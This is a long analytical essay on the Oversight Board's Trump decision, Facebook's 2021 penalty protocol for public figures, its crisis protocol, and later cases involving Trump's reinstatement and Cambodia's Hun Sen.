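Several of the Board's other recommendations covered who should make these decisions and what Facebook should disclose about them. Specialists who know a country's language and politics should review political speech by highly influential users. Facebook should protect these specialists from political and economic pressure, including from governments that want to silence their opponents. It should explain how it selects accounts for cross-check and publish error rates for both that process and ordinary enforcement. It should also document any other special procedures for influential users and explain how the newsworthiness allowance applies to them. Finally, the Board called for a comprehensive and open review of Facebook's contribution to the false narrative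 of electoral fraud and to the tensions that led to January 6. Such a review would have covered much of what the company had declined to discuss during the case.

The last recommendation, which most directly addressed the original problem, urged Facebook to develop and publish a policy for crises and novel situations in which its regular processes would not prevent imminent harm. The Board accepted that nobody can always anticipate such situations, so it asked Facebook to set out in advance the limits within which it would act, rather than list emergencies with a penalty for each. One of those limits should be a duty to review any emergency decision within a fixed time. The Board let Facebook decide how long that time would be and who would carry out the review.

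## The dispute over sending the penalty back to Facebook

The ruling frustrated both people who wanted Trump banned permanently and people who wanted him reinstated. In Axios' *Oversight Board knocks Facebook for "lazy" Trump referral* (2021), Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, called the process an "illegitimate and anti-democratic circus". Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers said in the same article that handing the decision back to Facebook after months of secret deliberation called the Board's purpose into question. In Tech Policy Press' *Civil Rights and Watchdog Groups React to Facebook Oversight Board Decision*, Madihha Ahussain of Muslim Advocates objected that Facebook could now let Trump return in six months.

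Some free speech lawyers were less critical of the ruling. Jameel Jaffer, director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, called it "thoughtful and persuasive" in the institute's *Knight Institute Responds to Oversight Board's Decision*. His colleague Katy Glenn Bass still worried that Facebook was using the Board as a "fig leaf". Before the ruling, the institute had urged the Board not to decide until Facebook commissioned an independent study of how the platform's design had contributed to January 6.

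### Who should choose the penalty

The most detailed criticism came from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), who published *It's Not Over. The Oversight Board's Trump Decision Is Just the Start* on the day of the ruling. She thought the Board's job was to constrain Facebook's discretion and that it had mostly refused to do it. The Board had said that Facebook makes the rules and the Board checks them, much as a court reviews a government's actions. Douek replied that courts leave policy to legislatures because voters can remove legislators who make bad policy, but nobody can vote out Facebook's management, and years of controversy had not slowed the company's growth. She argued that the Board was necessary because no other check existed, and noted that its co-chairs had promised "final and binding decisions" when Facebook first announced the Board.

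Douek also suspected the Board of protecting its own standing. A Pew poll released that day found Americans almost evenly split on whether Trump should return to social media, so any final answer would have angered about half of them. Robby Soave (2021) made the point more bluntly in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Initial Suspension of Trump*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. The Board had accused Facebook of avoiding its responsibilities, but Zuckerberg could answer that he had created the Board so that someone else would make such decisions.

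Board members quickly defended themselves in public. Thorning-Schmidt told Axios that it was "a bit lazy" of Facebook to send over a penalty that was not in its own rules, and that the Board was not there to relieve the company of responsibility. NBC Philadelphia reported similar remarks by other members. Jamal Greene, a Columbia law professor, said the Board's job was to make sure Facebook did its job, not to make decisions about users "in the first instance".

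Michael McConnell, another co-chair, is a Stanford law professor and former federal appeals judge. In Fox News' *Facebook's rules are 'in shambles, unclear,' says oversight board co-chair* (2021), he said Facebook needed the six months to fix its opaque and inconsistent rules before applying them to Trump. He gave a fuller defense on a 2021 podcast of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. He said Facebook's January 7 announcement had led most people to expect a review within two weeks and then a firm decision, but Facebook instead "tossed the case" to the Board without deciding how long the suspension would last. He also said on the podcast that he favored running the Board more like a court, which decides only the matter before it and does not comment further on its opinions.

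A better argument for the Board's restraint than the comparison with courts is that if the Board had chosen, say, a two-year suspension, it would have invented a penalty, as Facebook had. Facebook's published explanations described no suspension of that length. The Board could have avoided inventing a penalty only by choosing a short standard block, which would have run out long before, or a permanent ban.

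This doesn't answer Douek's narrower complaint. She agreed with the minority that the Board should have set minimum criteria for Trump's return, which it could have done without choosing a penalty. She also thought the Board had largely avoided Facebook's second question, about political leaders in general, because it discussed no other leader's account and offered little specific guidance. That seems too harsh on the recommendations, which did say how Facebook should end or renew a suspension. But they were not binding, and Douek is probably right about the criteria, because a binding minimum would have limited Facebook's discretion in Trump's case.

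Nathaniel Persily (2021), a Stanford law professor, pointed out in *Yes, Facebook's Oversight Board upheld Trump's suspension. But here's the bigger issue* that the Board had also enlarged its own powers. Facebook had designed the Board to approve or reject the company's decisions, but the Board had now given itself a remand power, which let it send a decision back to Facebook to redo. Persily could not tell whether the Board meant to use this power for account removals generally. Kenji Yoshino, a Board member, later said in the National Constitution Center's *Meet the Facebook Supreme Court* that rejecting the indefinite suspension was the most important thing the Board did in the case, more important than upholding the ban.

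### The argument from general powers

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, would have let the indefinite suspension stand. In TechFreedom's *Facebook Oversight Board Rightly Upholds Trump Ban*, he said the Board had good reason to "maintain Facebook's authority to make the ban indefinite", because a website has the right to make its own value judgments, as a newspaper does. The open-ended suspension clause in Facebook's Terms of Service could also support his position.

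Access Now's *Facebook Oversight Board* (2021) took a similar position on human rights grounds. The digital rights organization considered the suspension necessary and proportionate, and was "alarmed" that the Board had faulted Facebook for imposing it without sufficiently clear terms. But it also told Facebook to clarify those terms immediately. Access Now's view of the danger is relevant to whether the suspension was necessary, while the Board's objection was about legality.

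McConnell rejected the penalty for two separate reasons. It was not in Facebook's rules, and it was too vague. The Terms of Service are a fair answer to the first, because a power to "suspend" might include suspending someone with no end date. They don't answer the second. McConnell said that an indefinite suspension keeps a speaker "dancing on a string", and a general power to suspend still lets Facebook decide when the suspension ends.

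Just Security's *Facebook Oversight Board's Decision on Trump Sets Up New Tests* raised the possibility that Facebook could keep indefinite suspensions if it wrote proper rules for them. The decision seemed to let Facebook create such a penalty for all users, with public criteria for imposing and lifting it. But Board members' remarks suggested they expected the company to choose from its existing penalties.

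### No penalty without law

This dispute rests on an old principle of criminal law, often called *nulla poena sine lege*, "no penalty without law". A court may punish someone only with a penalty that the law already provided when the person acted. The law must also be definite enough to limit the judge, and the judge may not stretch it to cover cases it does not mention. The principle gives people fair warning and stops those in power from devising special punishments for their enemies. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes a version that forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offense.

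The Board relied on the legality requirement for restrictions on speech and did not cite Article 15, which covers only criminal offenses. But its members used language similar to Article 15's. John Samples, a Board member and a vice-president of the libertarian Cato Institute, said Facebook had enforced a rule "that didn't exist at the time". Trump's side had made much the same complaint about the transfer of power.

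Criminal law's demand for a definite penalty also makes sense for a platform. Criminal law allows some open-ended sentences, such as life imprisonment with the possibility of parole, but a statute normally provides for them and sets out how and when the prisoner can be considered for release. Facebook made no such arrangement for Trump's suspension.

The demand for a *prior* rule fits less well. Facebook's terms already provided for a permanent ban, and a suspension is hardly heavier. The Board did not insist on a prior rule either. To carry out its order, Facebook would probably have to write new rules and apply them to posts Trump had already made. A criminal court could not ordinarily invite a legislature to do this to a defendant unless the new penalty was lighter. The Board's remedy therefore permitted some of the after-the-fact rulemaking that Trump's side had objected to.

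This is defensible, since losing an account is not like going to prison, but it means the Board enforced only part of the principle. It protected users against a penalty without limits, but not against one that Facebook wrote down afterward. Publishing a rule in advance restrains a platform less than a statute restrains a prosecutor, because the platform can rewrite its own rules. A published rule restrains the platform mostly because it has to apply the same rule to the next user.

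### Permanent and indefinite bans

In praising the ruling, Jaffer said that Facebook had been wrong to ban Trump "permanently" without clear standards. The ban was actually indefinite, and Facebook's published penalties included permanent bans. Thorning-Schmidt told Sifted, which covers European technology companies, that Facebook should have either suspended Trump for a defined period or permanently deleted his accounts.

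This looks perverse at first, because most users would prefer an indefinite suspension, which Facebook could lift after a month, to a permanent ban. If the published rules allow the ban but not the indefinite suspension, a company that wants to follow them has a reason to choose the harsher penalty.

A permanent ban satisfies the demand for a published penalty but may still fail the proportionality requirement. If the aim is to prevent violence, a permanent ban will usually outlast the danger, and Facebook would have to show that a fixed suspension, renewed if the risk continued, would not be enough. The Board recommended that kind of suspension for influential users, which makes a permanent ban harder to justify.

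Douek pointed out that the Board never said whether a permanent ban can be proportionate. Its emphasis on proportionality suggested to her that it would accept one only in extreme cases. The minority's opinion and the recommendations both left room for a permanent ban. Three lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Ruane, Eidelman and Granick, opposed a lifetime ban. They thought Facebook should mainly remove individual statements that broke its rules, because the public has a strong interest in what political leaders say and because courts had used Trump's tweets as evidence in challenges to his official acts.

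The ACLU lawyers also identified a practical problem that the test cannot solve. Users could not appeal account suspensions to the Board, so if Facebook banned Trump permanently, the Board would have no say unless the company referred the case again. Samples thought it might come back, and said that the Board could then have to vote the penalty up or down. But the safeguard against an excessive ban would still depend on the company that had imposed it. This is a more serious weakness than the apparent preference for harsh penalties, because the Board could not correct it by interpreting the rules differently.

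### A government's standard for a private company

People who thought the suspension itself was wrong usually called it censorship. Judicial Watch, a conservative organization, used the word in the headline of its statement. Roll Call's *Facebook oversight board upholds Trump ban, but opens door to his return* quoted a statement from Trump saying that free speech had "been taken away from the president of the United States". McConnell answered on Fox News that Trump was a customer of Facebook, not a citizen of it, and that no American judge would find a violation of his free speech rights. When the interviewer raised the company's power to limit a politician's reach, McConnell said that whether to regulate or break up large platforms was up to Congress.

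His answer invites an objection to the Board's method, which holds Facebook to a test designed for governments even though Facebook is not one. Persily noted that many of Facebook's ordinary rules, including those on hate speech and disinformation, would be unconstitutional if the US government adopted them. The Board had earlier faulted Facebook for removing a breast cancer video under its nudity rule. A law against such videos would plainly violate human rights, Persily wrote, but a company that filters nude pictures with algorithms and too few moderators raises different concerns, and there are plenty of other places online to see them.

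The usual reply is that Facebook agreed to be held to human rights standards, through its own commitments and the Board's charter. That explains why the Board may apply some human rights standard to Facebook, but not what the standard requires of a company. Persily found the Guiding Principles unobjectionable but of little help with concrete cases. Douek complained that the Board had twice mentioned the problem of adapting law written for states to Facebook without addressing it.

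Judging the penalty, however, does not depend much on solving that problem. Barthold (2021), in *Facebook Oversight Board*, argued that experts cannot give right and wrong answers about content moderation, because the hard cases depend on how much someone values free speech relative to public order. He may be right about whether Trump belonged on Facebook, but people with very different values can read Facebook's rules and check whether they described an indefinite suspension. McConnell's complaint that the penalty was not in the rules assumes only that a company should follow its own rules, which it would have reason to do without any treaty.

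The human rights standard supports a stronger objection to the rule on praise, and the ACLU lawyers thought the Board had been too easy on Facebook about that rule. They called it "disturbingly nebulous" and feared that Facebook could use its ban on support for organized crime against people planning a protest after curfew. On January 6, Facebook did ban calls for protests that would break Washington's curfew, even peaceful ones.

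### Writing rules for emergencies

Facebook presented the ruling as approval of its emergency powers. In *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, Clegg welcomed the Board's recognition that "unprecedented circumstances justified the exceptional measure we took". The Board had accepted the suspension on those grounds, but not its indefinite length, which was the most exceptional part of the measure.

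Still, Clegg's position has some support from people with no stake in Facebook. Verdict's *What Facebook and Its Oversight Board Got Right and Wrong* (2021), a column on a legal commentary site, argued that the Board had asked for the impossible, because a company can only gain flexibility by giving up some clarity. Clear rules let people know in advance what will happen but work badly in cases nobody foresaw, while standards flexible enough to take account of circumstances are vague. The column counted 21 uses of the word "context" in the Board's opinion, a sign that the Board needed flexible standards too.

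Douek likewise found it hard to blame Facebook for not developing a full policy during the emergency. She added that the suspension was indefinite partly because the company was waiting for the Board. That can explain why the suspension stayed indefinite after Facebook referred the case on January 21, but Facebook had announced the indefinite extension two weeks earlier.

The dilemma in the Verdict column applies to only some parts of an emergency rule. Whether a danger has passed will always be a matter of judgment, but Facebook could commit to a deadline for making that judgment, as the Board had recommended, without knowing anything about the emergency. A deadline would not ensure that Facebook judged the danger correctly, but it would keep the company from putting off the judgment.

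## The penalty rule Facebook wrote in June 2021

On June 4, 2021, thirty days after the ruling, Facebook published a rule that set fixed terms for suspending public figures during unrest, with a review at the end of each term. It applied the rule to Trump the same day. Clegg (2021), in *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*, announced the two-year suspension and conceded that in January the company had lacked adequate "enforcement protocols" for such events. He said in a television interview that weekend that Facebook "was wrong" to suspend Trump in an "indefinite way", according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook VP Defends Trump Suspension But Promises Future Transparency*.

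### How the protocol works

Facebook reasoned that public figures have more influence than other users and so can do more harm, and that its usual maximum of thirty days might be too short while violence is still going on. In its formal response to the Board, Facebook wrote that the new scale applies when a public figure breaks its rules "in ways that incite or celebrate ongoing violent disorder or civil unrest". Because the unrest must be "ongoing", the rule doesn't cover a president who spends two months telling followers that an election was stolen while no riot is under way. Facebook would have to deal with him under its ordinary rules, if at all.

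Meta's *Restricting accounts by public figures* (2023), a January 2023 version of the protocol, defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers on social media, and people who receive substantial news coverage. A mayor would have to qualify through followers or news coverage. The category is wider than the "political leaders" Facebook had asked the Board about, and closer to the Board's view that influence matters more than office.

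Facebook sets the length of a restriction based on the severity of the violation and the person's earlier violations. It also considers how severe the violence is, including any physical harm, and the person's influence over and relationship to the people engaged in it. The formal response gave only the minimum and maximum length of a first restriction, one month and two years. The 2023 version includes the steps between them. Meta's example of a middle case is a public figure who shares a link to a terrorist group's statement just after an attack.

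| Violation | First restriction, during unrest | After the person has returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most violations | One month | One month |
| More serious | Six or twelve months | Two years |
| Severe or extreme | Two years | Permanent disabling of the account |

When a term ends, Facebook asks experts to assess whether the risk to public safety has receded. It considers instances of violence, restrictions on peaceful assembly and other signs of civil unrest. If it finds that a serious risk remains, it extends the restriction for another set period and then reassesses, repeating this until the risk has receded.

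A public figure who returns from a suspension faces harsher treatment than other users. Under the ordinary strike system, a first offender might get only a warning, but a returning public figure is restricted for a month for most new violations, whether or not there is unrest. Facebook will also disable the account of someone who keeps breaking the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions, even if no single post is extreme. Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023), last updated in November 2024, has the same scale of first restrictions.

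### Why Trump received the maximum

Clegg gave the January 6 posts the highest penalty on the scale, citing "the gravity of the circumstances". He did not publish an assessment under the protocol's factors, but the Board's findings on the severity of the posts, the violence and Trump's influence cover most of them. Trump's earlier record is harder to assess, because Facebook had not penalized the account for its previous violations.

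Clegg explained the two-year maximum by saying that the term had to allow a safe period after the acts of incitement, deter Trump and others, and be proportionate to the violation. These criteria broadly follow the Board's order and advice, but, as with most sentencing scales, they don't determine an exact length. Eighteen months or three years would have met them about equally well.

Clegg's word "incitement" was also stronger than the finding behind the penalty, that Trump had praised the rioters. The protocol covers both celebrating and inciting violence, so the suspension did not require a finding of incitement.

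Two years was the highest penalty under the protocol, but Facebook could still permanently disable an account for certain very severe violations. Many people wanted it to do that to Trump, while others thought a private company should never have suspended a president. Clegg acknowledged both groups and said Facebook's job was to be as proportionate, fair and transparent as possible.

The term ran from January 7, 2021, the day Facebook extended the original 24-hour block, so Trump had already served 148 days when Clegg announced it. It would end on January 7, 2023 at the earliest (GBH, *Trump Suspended From Facebook For 2 Years*, 2021), nearly two years before the next presidential election. In *Facebook's Responses in the Trump Case* (Lawfare, 2021), Douek remarked that the term was "coincidentally" too short to last through that election cycle, though she offered no evidence that Facebook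 had chosen it for that reason.

Other platforms handled Trump's suspension differently. Twitter had made its ban permanent, and YouTube said it might reinstate him once it judged that the danger of unrest had passed, according to *Facebook says elected officials should investigate its role in January 6* (Hendrix, 2021). YouTube's suspension therefore had a condition for ending but no end date, and the Board's ruling is unclear about such suspensions.

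Trump called the decision an insult to the people who had voted for him (Svokos and Stoddart, 2021, *Facebook suspension of Trump to last 2 years*). The next day he told a Republican convention in North Carolina that he was "not too interested" in returning.

### What the rule fixed and what it left open

The protocol fixed the defects on which the Board had based its ruling. Anyone could now read that such suspensions existed, what would trigger them and how long they could initially last. Trump knew when Facebook would next have to make a decision about him. If the company left the matter alone, as it had between January 20 and the ruling, it would now be breaking a published commitment.

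Still, much of the rule depends on terms that Facebook did not define. Just Security's *A Deeper Dive* pointed out that the company had not specified what counts as "civil unrest" or how much news coverage makes someone a public figure. Nor did Facebook explain who decides that unrest has begun. These gaps would have mattered little on January 6, when a riot was clearly under way. They would matter more during a month of mostly peaceful protests with occasional clashes, in a country where the government calls every protest a riot. Facebook could then impose either a thirty-day block or a two-year suspension for the same post, depending on whether it classified the protests as civil unrest.

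Facebook was just as vague about the experts. It didn't name them, explain how it would choose them, or promise to publish their advice. Clegg mentioned them in his announcement, but the formal response of the same day reads only "we will assess". In both versions Facebook decides whether to extend the suspension, so it can reject the experts' advice.

Facebook's test for extending a suspension also differs from the one the Oversight Board had recommended. The Board wanted renewal to depend on whether the user still posed a serious risk of inciting violence or other lawless action. Facebook's test is whether there is a serious risk to public safety, and the signs it listed are all conditions in the country. Under this wording, a suspended politician might behave impeccably for two years and stay suspended because other people were rioting. A government could even help prolong an opponent's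 suspension by banning demonstrations, since restrictions on assembly are among the signs. Facebook would presumably resist that reading, but nothing in the protocol excludes it.

Almost immediately, Trump again called the 2020 election corrupt in his convention speech, and ABC's George Stephanopoulos asked Clegg whether the same speech in January 2023 would extend the suspension. Morales (2021), in *Facebook executive defends 2-year ban for Trump*, reports that Clegg found it "very difficult" to make hypothetical judgments and added that nobody wanted a private company checking everything people say for accuracy and throwing them off the platform for errors. That suggests the speech would not have extended the suspension, but Clegg did not say so. The Board's minority would have required Trump to stop making such claims before he could return, but under the protocol he could not tell whether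 they counted.

The protocol also doesn't limit the number or length of extensions, so a suspension could in principle last for the rest of someone's life, as it could under the renewable suspensions the Board had recommended. But each extension requires Facebook to find a serious risk and announce a new date, and outsiders can compare that finding with the news.

This safeguard works only if the user returns when Facebook makes no finding, and the texts are inconsistent on this point. Under the protocol, Facebook extends the restriction if it determines that a serious risk remains, which implies that otherwise the restriction lapses. But according to the title of Clegg's announcement, Trump would "only be reinstated if conditions permit", and ABC's reporters understood that he would not return automatically. The Board had asked Facebook to assess the risk before a suspension expired. Facebook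 promised to assess it "at the conclusion" of the period, but did not explain what would happen to the account if the assessment took longer than expected.

### A penalty written after the posts

Facebook published the two-year penalty in June and applied it to posts from January. Trump's side had complained to the Board about a rule that did not exist until after the events, and that complaint applies literally to the June protocol.

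The obvious legal comparison is Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans heavier retroactive penalties but gives an offender the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced later, according to the text reproduced by the Australian Human Rights Commission. *A Commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* notes that Article 15 concerns only criminal law, but the comparison is still useful because the article treats harsher and milder changes differently.

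The two-year suspension was about 24 times as long as the longest standard restriction when Trump posted, which was thirty days. It was lighter than permanent disabling, which Facebook's terms already allowed for a serious violation. Facebook's first response, a 24-hour block, supports comparing the suspension with the thirty-day restriction. But Article 15's test is which penalty was applicable, and permanent disabling was. On that basis, Trump lost nothing he had been entitled to keep, and the retroactivity did him little injustice.

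A more serious worry is that Facebook wrote the rule with Trump in mind. It announced the general scale of penalties and Trump's place on it in the same document, and Clegg named Trump as someone the penalty had to deter when he explained why a severe violation should bring a two-year suspension. A legislature that wrote a sentencing law this way would invite the suspicion that it had chosen one defendant's sentence first and written the law to fit.

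Just Security, by contrast, thought the protocol formalized an existing practice, as in Facebook's blocking of Myanmar's military and its ban on groups promoting QAnon, a conspiracy movement. Those cases don't soften the objection, because in both of them Facebook removed accounts or groups outright, which is a precedent for a ban but not for a long suspension with an end date.

It is unclear whether the Board wanted a new penalty. In its press release, the Oversight Board (2021) called on Facebook to choose a penalty "consistent with its normal rules", and in May those rules had no penalty between thirty days and permanent disabling. The full decision expressly mentioned modified rules only in connection with restoring the accounts. Verdict's column nevertheless took the order to mean that Facebook should adopt a clear policy and apply it to Trump, and Facebook seems to have understood it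 the same way. Responding on its blog, the Board noted that the company had "promptly determined a penalty" within the time allowed, and did not object to the penalty being new.

The main protection against a rule written for one person is that Facebook must later apply it to others it didn't have in mind. Clegg hoped the rule would be applied only "in the rarest circumstances". It is reasonable to hope that riots will be rare, but outsiders would then have few other cases to compare with Trump's.

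### Facebook's answers to the recommendations

Facebook committed to implementing 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations fully and one in part, refused one, and was still assessing two. The Board said it was "encouraged" and expected the changes to make moderation clearer, more consistent and more transparent, though it was still studying the details. Douek called this "too generous".

The count of 15 makes Facebook's response look better than it was. Five of those answers only refer to another answer, and the protocol accounts for four of the 15 commitments. Some of the others describe things Facebook was already doing. The Board had asked it to resist pressure from governments that want to silence their opponents, and Facebook marked this as fully implemented because it already had a procedure for formal legal requests. Just Security objected that the Board's main concern seemed to be informal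 pressure, which the answer did not address. The commitment to write a crisis policy was more substantial, but in June it was only a plan.

Facebook had kept the details of its strikes system secret since 2018, so publishing them was a real change. Users could now read how the company counted strikes and calculated restrictions, and learn that a strike expired after a year. Account Status, which Facebook had launched earlier in 2021, let people see their penalties and the reasons for them. Facebook promised to extend it to Instagram, and Meta's *Restricting accounts* now describes it on both services.

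Douek welcomed the detail but counted eight uses of "may" in the policy on restricting accounts, and found no explanation of when Facebook would depart from its usual practice. For example, a violation may result in a strike, and a user may lose access to live video for a period that "normally" lasts one to thirty days. The strikes policy does more to give users notice than to restrain Facebook, though legality is meant to do both.

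Facebook also dropped its 2019 presumption that what politicians say is newsworthy. It would weigh public interest against harm the same way for everyone, and would begin publishing the cases in which it left up a post that broke the rules. Douek expected little to change, because Facebook could still consider the speaker's identity and continued to exempt politicians from fact-checking. She argued that the balancing test was still too vague for anyone to predict or challenge its results. She thought the Board was partly to blame, because it had told Facebook to treat all users alike, protect political speech and be wary of powerful speakers, without indicating how much weight to give each.

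Facebook refused outright to report error rates for cross-check, saying it was "not feasible" to track them because its systems for measuring accuracy were not designed for such a small number of decisions. Douek and Just Security both found this hard to accept, since a small number of decisions should be easier to count. Facebook could at least have reported how many posts went through cross-check and how often the second reviewers overturned the first.

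Facebook said it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation to review its own role in January 6, which overstated what it offered. It pointed to a research partnership with nearly 20 outside academics on the 2020 election, promised not to restrict what they published, and extended their data collection to the end of February 2021. It did not agree to the open review of its design and policies that the Board had requested. Facebook wrote that responsibility for the attack "lies with the insurrectionists and those who encouraged them" and that elected officials should lead any objective review. As Hendrix noted, a proposal for an investigation had passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate, so it was unclear whether elected officials would conduct one.

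Facebook was better placed to review its role than this answer suggests, because its staff had already done some of the work. BuzzFeed News had obtained an internal report on how the "Stop the Steal" movement grew through Facebook's groups and pages. Just Security's *How Facebook Is Misleading the Public About Its Role in January 6* quotes the report's finding that "the harm existed at the network level", and that Facebook had too few policies for coordinated harm by real users. The protocol does not address that problem because it penalizes one prominent person at a time, after the violence has started.

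## How the rule was used and relaxed, 2022 to 2025

Facebook promised a crisis policy in June 2021 but took more than a year to publish it. Meta (2022) reported in a quarterly update that it had approved a Crisis Policy Protocol that January at its Policy Forum, a meeting where the company's specialists discuss proposed changes to its rules. Staff then wrote a playbook for declaring a crisis, assigned responsibilities to teams and studied the measures Meta had used in earlier crises. On a press call on August 25, 2022, Meta (2022) told reporters that it was publishing the protocol.

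### The crisis protocol

Meta published only a description of the protocol. According to the quarterly update, the full version contains criteria for recognizing a crisis that may need an "extraordinary policy response" and indicators of its severity. Meta uses these to choose measures that fit the risk and are consistent with its past responses. It consulted more than 50 outside experts while writing the protocol.

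Meta's public page, *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022), describes the protocol as "internal" and gives neither its criteria nor its indicators. It explains that Meta assesses the risk of imminent harm on and off its platforms, learns from past crises and wants to remain flexible. It doesn't define a crisis, list the measures Meta may take or specify how long they may last. It also sets no deadline for reviewing an emergency decision, although the Board had asked for one in the Trump case.

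The Board asked again in October 2022, in a case from Ethiopia's civil war. In a post, the communications office of the Tigray regional government had called on the national army to turn its guns on the prime minister's "group" and warned soldiers that they would die if they did not surrender. Two Amharic-speaking reviewers found no violation. Meta had set up a temporary operations team the day before the post appeared. That team sent the post to experts, who disagreed with the reviewers, and Meta removed it after about two days.

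In *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's removal of a post but found that the company lacked a "principled and transparent framework" for moderating content in conflict zones. It noted that some observers thought Meta had quickly made exceptions to its violence rule for the war in Ukraine but had responded too slowly to conflicts elsewhere. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but outsiders could not assess them without knowing Meta's criteria. The Board asked Meta to publish information about its Crisis Policy Protocol as a separate policy within six months.

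Meta declined to publish the protocol in that form. It explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Calling for Violence* that the protocol "is not a policy per se" but a guide to using measures it already had. It pointed to slides it had published from its January 2022 forum, which included examples of situations it might treat as crises. Meta's distinction makes some sense for users, who can check the Community Standards to see whether a post is allowed. But legality is also meant to limit the people who enforce the rules, and the distinction makes less sense for that purpose.

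### Trump's return

Trump's two-year suspension was due to end on January 7, 2023, but Meta did not announce until January 25, 18 days late, that it would restore his accounts in the coming weeks. Stanford Law School's *Meta Reinstates Trump’s Accounts*, a discussion recorded that day, quoted the company's conclusion that the risk had "sufficiently receded" and that it should therefore keep to the two-year timeline. Trump did not get his accounts back until February, according to Dawn's *Meta lifts restrictions on Trump’s Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2024).

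This showed what would happen if the assessment took longer than the suspension, which the protocol for public figures had not specified. The published date probably did force Meta to make a decision, which nothing had forced it to do in early 2021. But although Meta had neither found that a serious risk remained nor announced an extension, Trump stayed suspended for a short time past that date, until Meta was ready to end the suspension.

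The risk assessment itself is hard to judge. Clegg's announcement mentioned the conduct of the 2022 midterm elections and expert assessments of the security environment, but it did not name the experts or include what they had written. The Oversight Board said the same day that Meta had briefed the Board's leaders on the process earlier that month and told the Board the outcome the day before, but that the decision "sat with Meta alone". The Board welcomed the fact that Meta had made an assessment, but asked for more details so that it could review how the company had carried out the ruling. It also wanted Meta to define the levels of severity and explain how the protocol for public figures related to the crisis protocol.

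Trump returned under special penalties for public figures who come back from a suspension. According to Malay Mail (2024), another violation could lead to a suspension of between one month and two years. The version of the protocol that Meta posted on January 30, 2023, was slightly milder than the June 2021 version. It dropped the sentence saying that in extreme cases Meta "will permanently disable" a returning user's account, so Meta was no longer committed to doing this. The change may have had little practical effect, because Meta kept its general power to disable accounts for persistent or very severe violations.

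The new version was stricter in another respect. Meta could act against a returning public figure's posts even if they broke no rule, as long as they contributed to "the sort of risk" that had led to the suspension. It could keep such posts out of people's feeds, including those of the person's own followers, while leaving them visible on the account. It could also remove the reshare button and, after repeated instances, temporarily restrict the person's access to advertising tools. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook to restore Trump with ‘guardrails’ to prevent violations* quoted Meta's examples of such posts, which were content that "delegitimizes an upcoming election" or relates to QAnon. The first example mentions only an upcoming election, so Trump could apparently keep complaining about the 2020 election.

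These measures are difficult to reconcile with a ruling that required clear rules for penalties. Meta said it might limit posts by Trump that broke neither the law nor its rules, but it gave only two examples, so he had to guess which other posts it might limit. The Board did not object, though it urged Meta to be transparent about using the measures. Its position is understandable, because in 2021 it had told Facebook to try milder measures before suspending anyone, and limiting a post's distribution is milder. But users are less likely to notice reduced distribution than a suspension, so vague criteria are arguably more of a problem here.

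### Hun Sen and the meaning of "ongoing violence"

The protocol's first prominent test outside the United States concerned Hun Sen, who had ruled Cambodia since 1985. On January 9, 2023, about six months before a general election, he gave a speech that was streamed live on his Facebook page. He told opponents who had accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat". He also said he could gather party members to "beat you up" and mentioned sending gangsters to people's homes. The video had about 600,000 views by the time the Board described it.

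Meta's automated systems closed the first user reports without human review, and two reviewers then found no violation. On January 18, the company's experts decided the speech broke the rule on violence and incitement, but they left it up under the newsworthiness allowance. Meta reasoned that the threats took up only a few minutes of a speech lasting an hour and 41 minutes, and that Cambodians had an interest in being warned about possible violence by their government, especially when local media did not report it.

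The Board rejected Meta's reasoning in *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), published on June 29. It noted that at least one Cambodian outlet, Voice of Democracy, had reported the threats, and that the government had since shut it down. Under Meta's reasoning, a leader who closes news outlets would make his own threats more newsworthy and therefore harder to remove. The Board ordered Meta to take down the video, and Meta did.

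The Board also called on Meta to suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for at least six months under the protocol for public figures. According to Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*, the Board had never told the company to shut down a government leader's account before. Although parts of the decision use the word "holds", the Board listed the suspension among its recommendations, so Meta was free to refuse.

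The protocol applies only during "ongoing violence or civil unrest", and Cambodia had no riot or war at the time. The Board conceded that Meta had defined neither term, but argued that violence can be ongoing even during apparent peace if leaders use repeated attacks and the threat of state violence to suppress dissent. There was evidence of this in Cambodia, where one independent outlet had counted more than 30 violent attacks on opposition activists between 2017 and 2022. Human Rights Watch had linked several attacks directly to the January speech. The Board thought applying the protocol was "clearly in line with the spirit of the policy".

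This is a persuasive account of what a good policy would cover, but a less persuasive reading of the policy Meta had written. The Board found that the protocol made clear that Hun Sen's conduct warranted suspension, yet in the same paragraph it told Meta to clarify the protocol's scope. The Board had refused in 2021 to let Facebook rely on a penalty that its rules did not describe, but in 2023 it stretched an undefined term to apply a described penalty to a case Meta said the protocol did not cover. Hun Sen surely knew that he was not allowed to threaten people with a bat, so he had fair notice of the content rule, but it is more doubtful whether he had notice of this penalty.

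The Board's recommended length doesn't quite follow from the protocol either. The Board placed both the severity of the violation and Hun Sen's influence "at the highest level", for which the published scale provides two years. It recommended a minimum of six months instead, because it did not see it as its role to make the first decision on length. Meta would use that time to review the situation and set a definite period. Before the suspension ended, Meta would assess the risk with information from people in Cambodia.

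Meta refused on August 28. In *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023), Meta described the protocol as a tool for crises of limited duration and said it had not designed the protocol for places where repression continues for an "indeterminate period of time". Applying it there might lead Meta to suspend a leader indefinitely, which the Board had objected to in Trump's case.

This argument has some merit, since the risk to public safety might never recede in a lasting dictatorship. But the problem comes largely from Meta's decision to tie extensions to conditions in the country. Under the test the Board had recommended in 2021, a leader who stopped making threats could return even if his government remained repressive.

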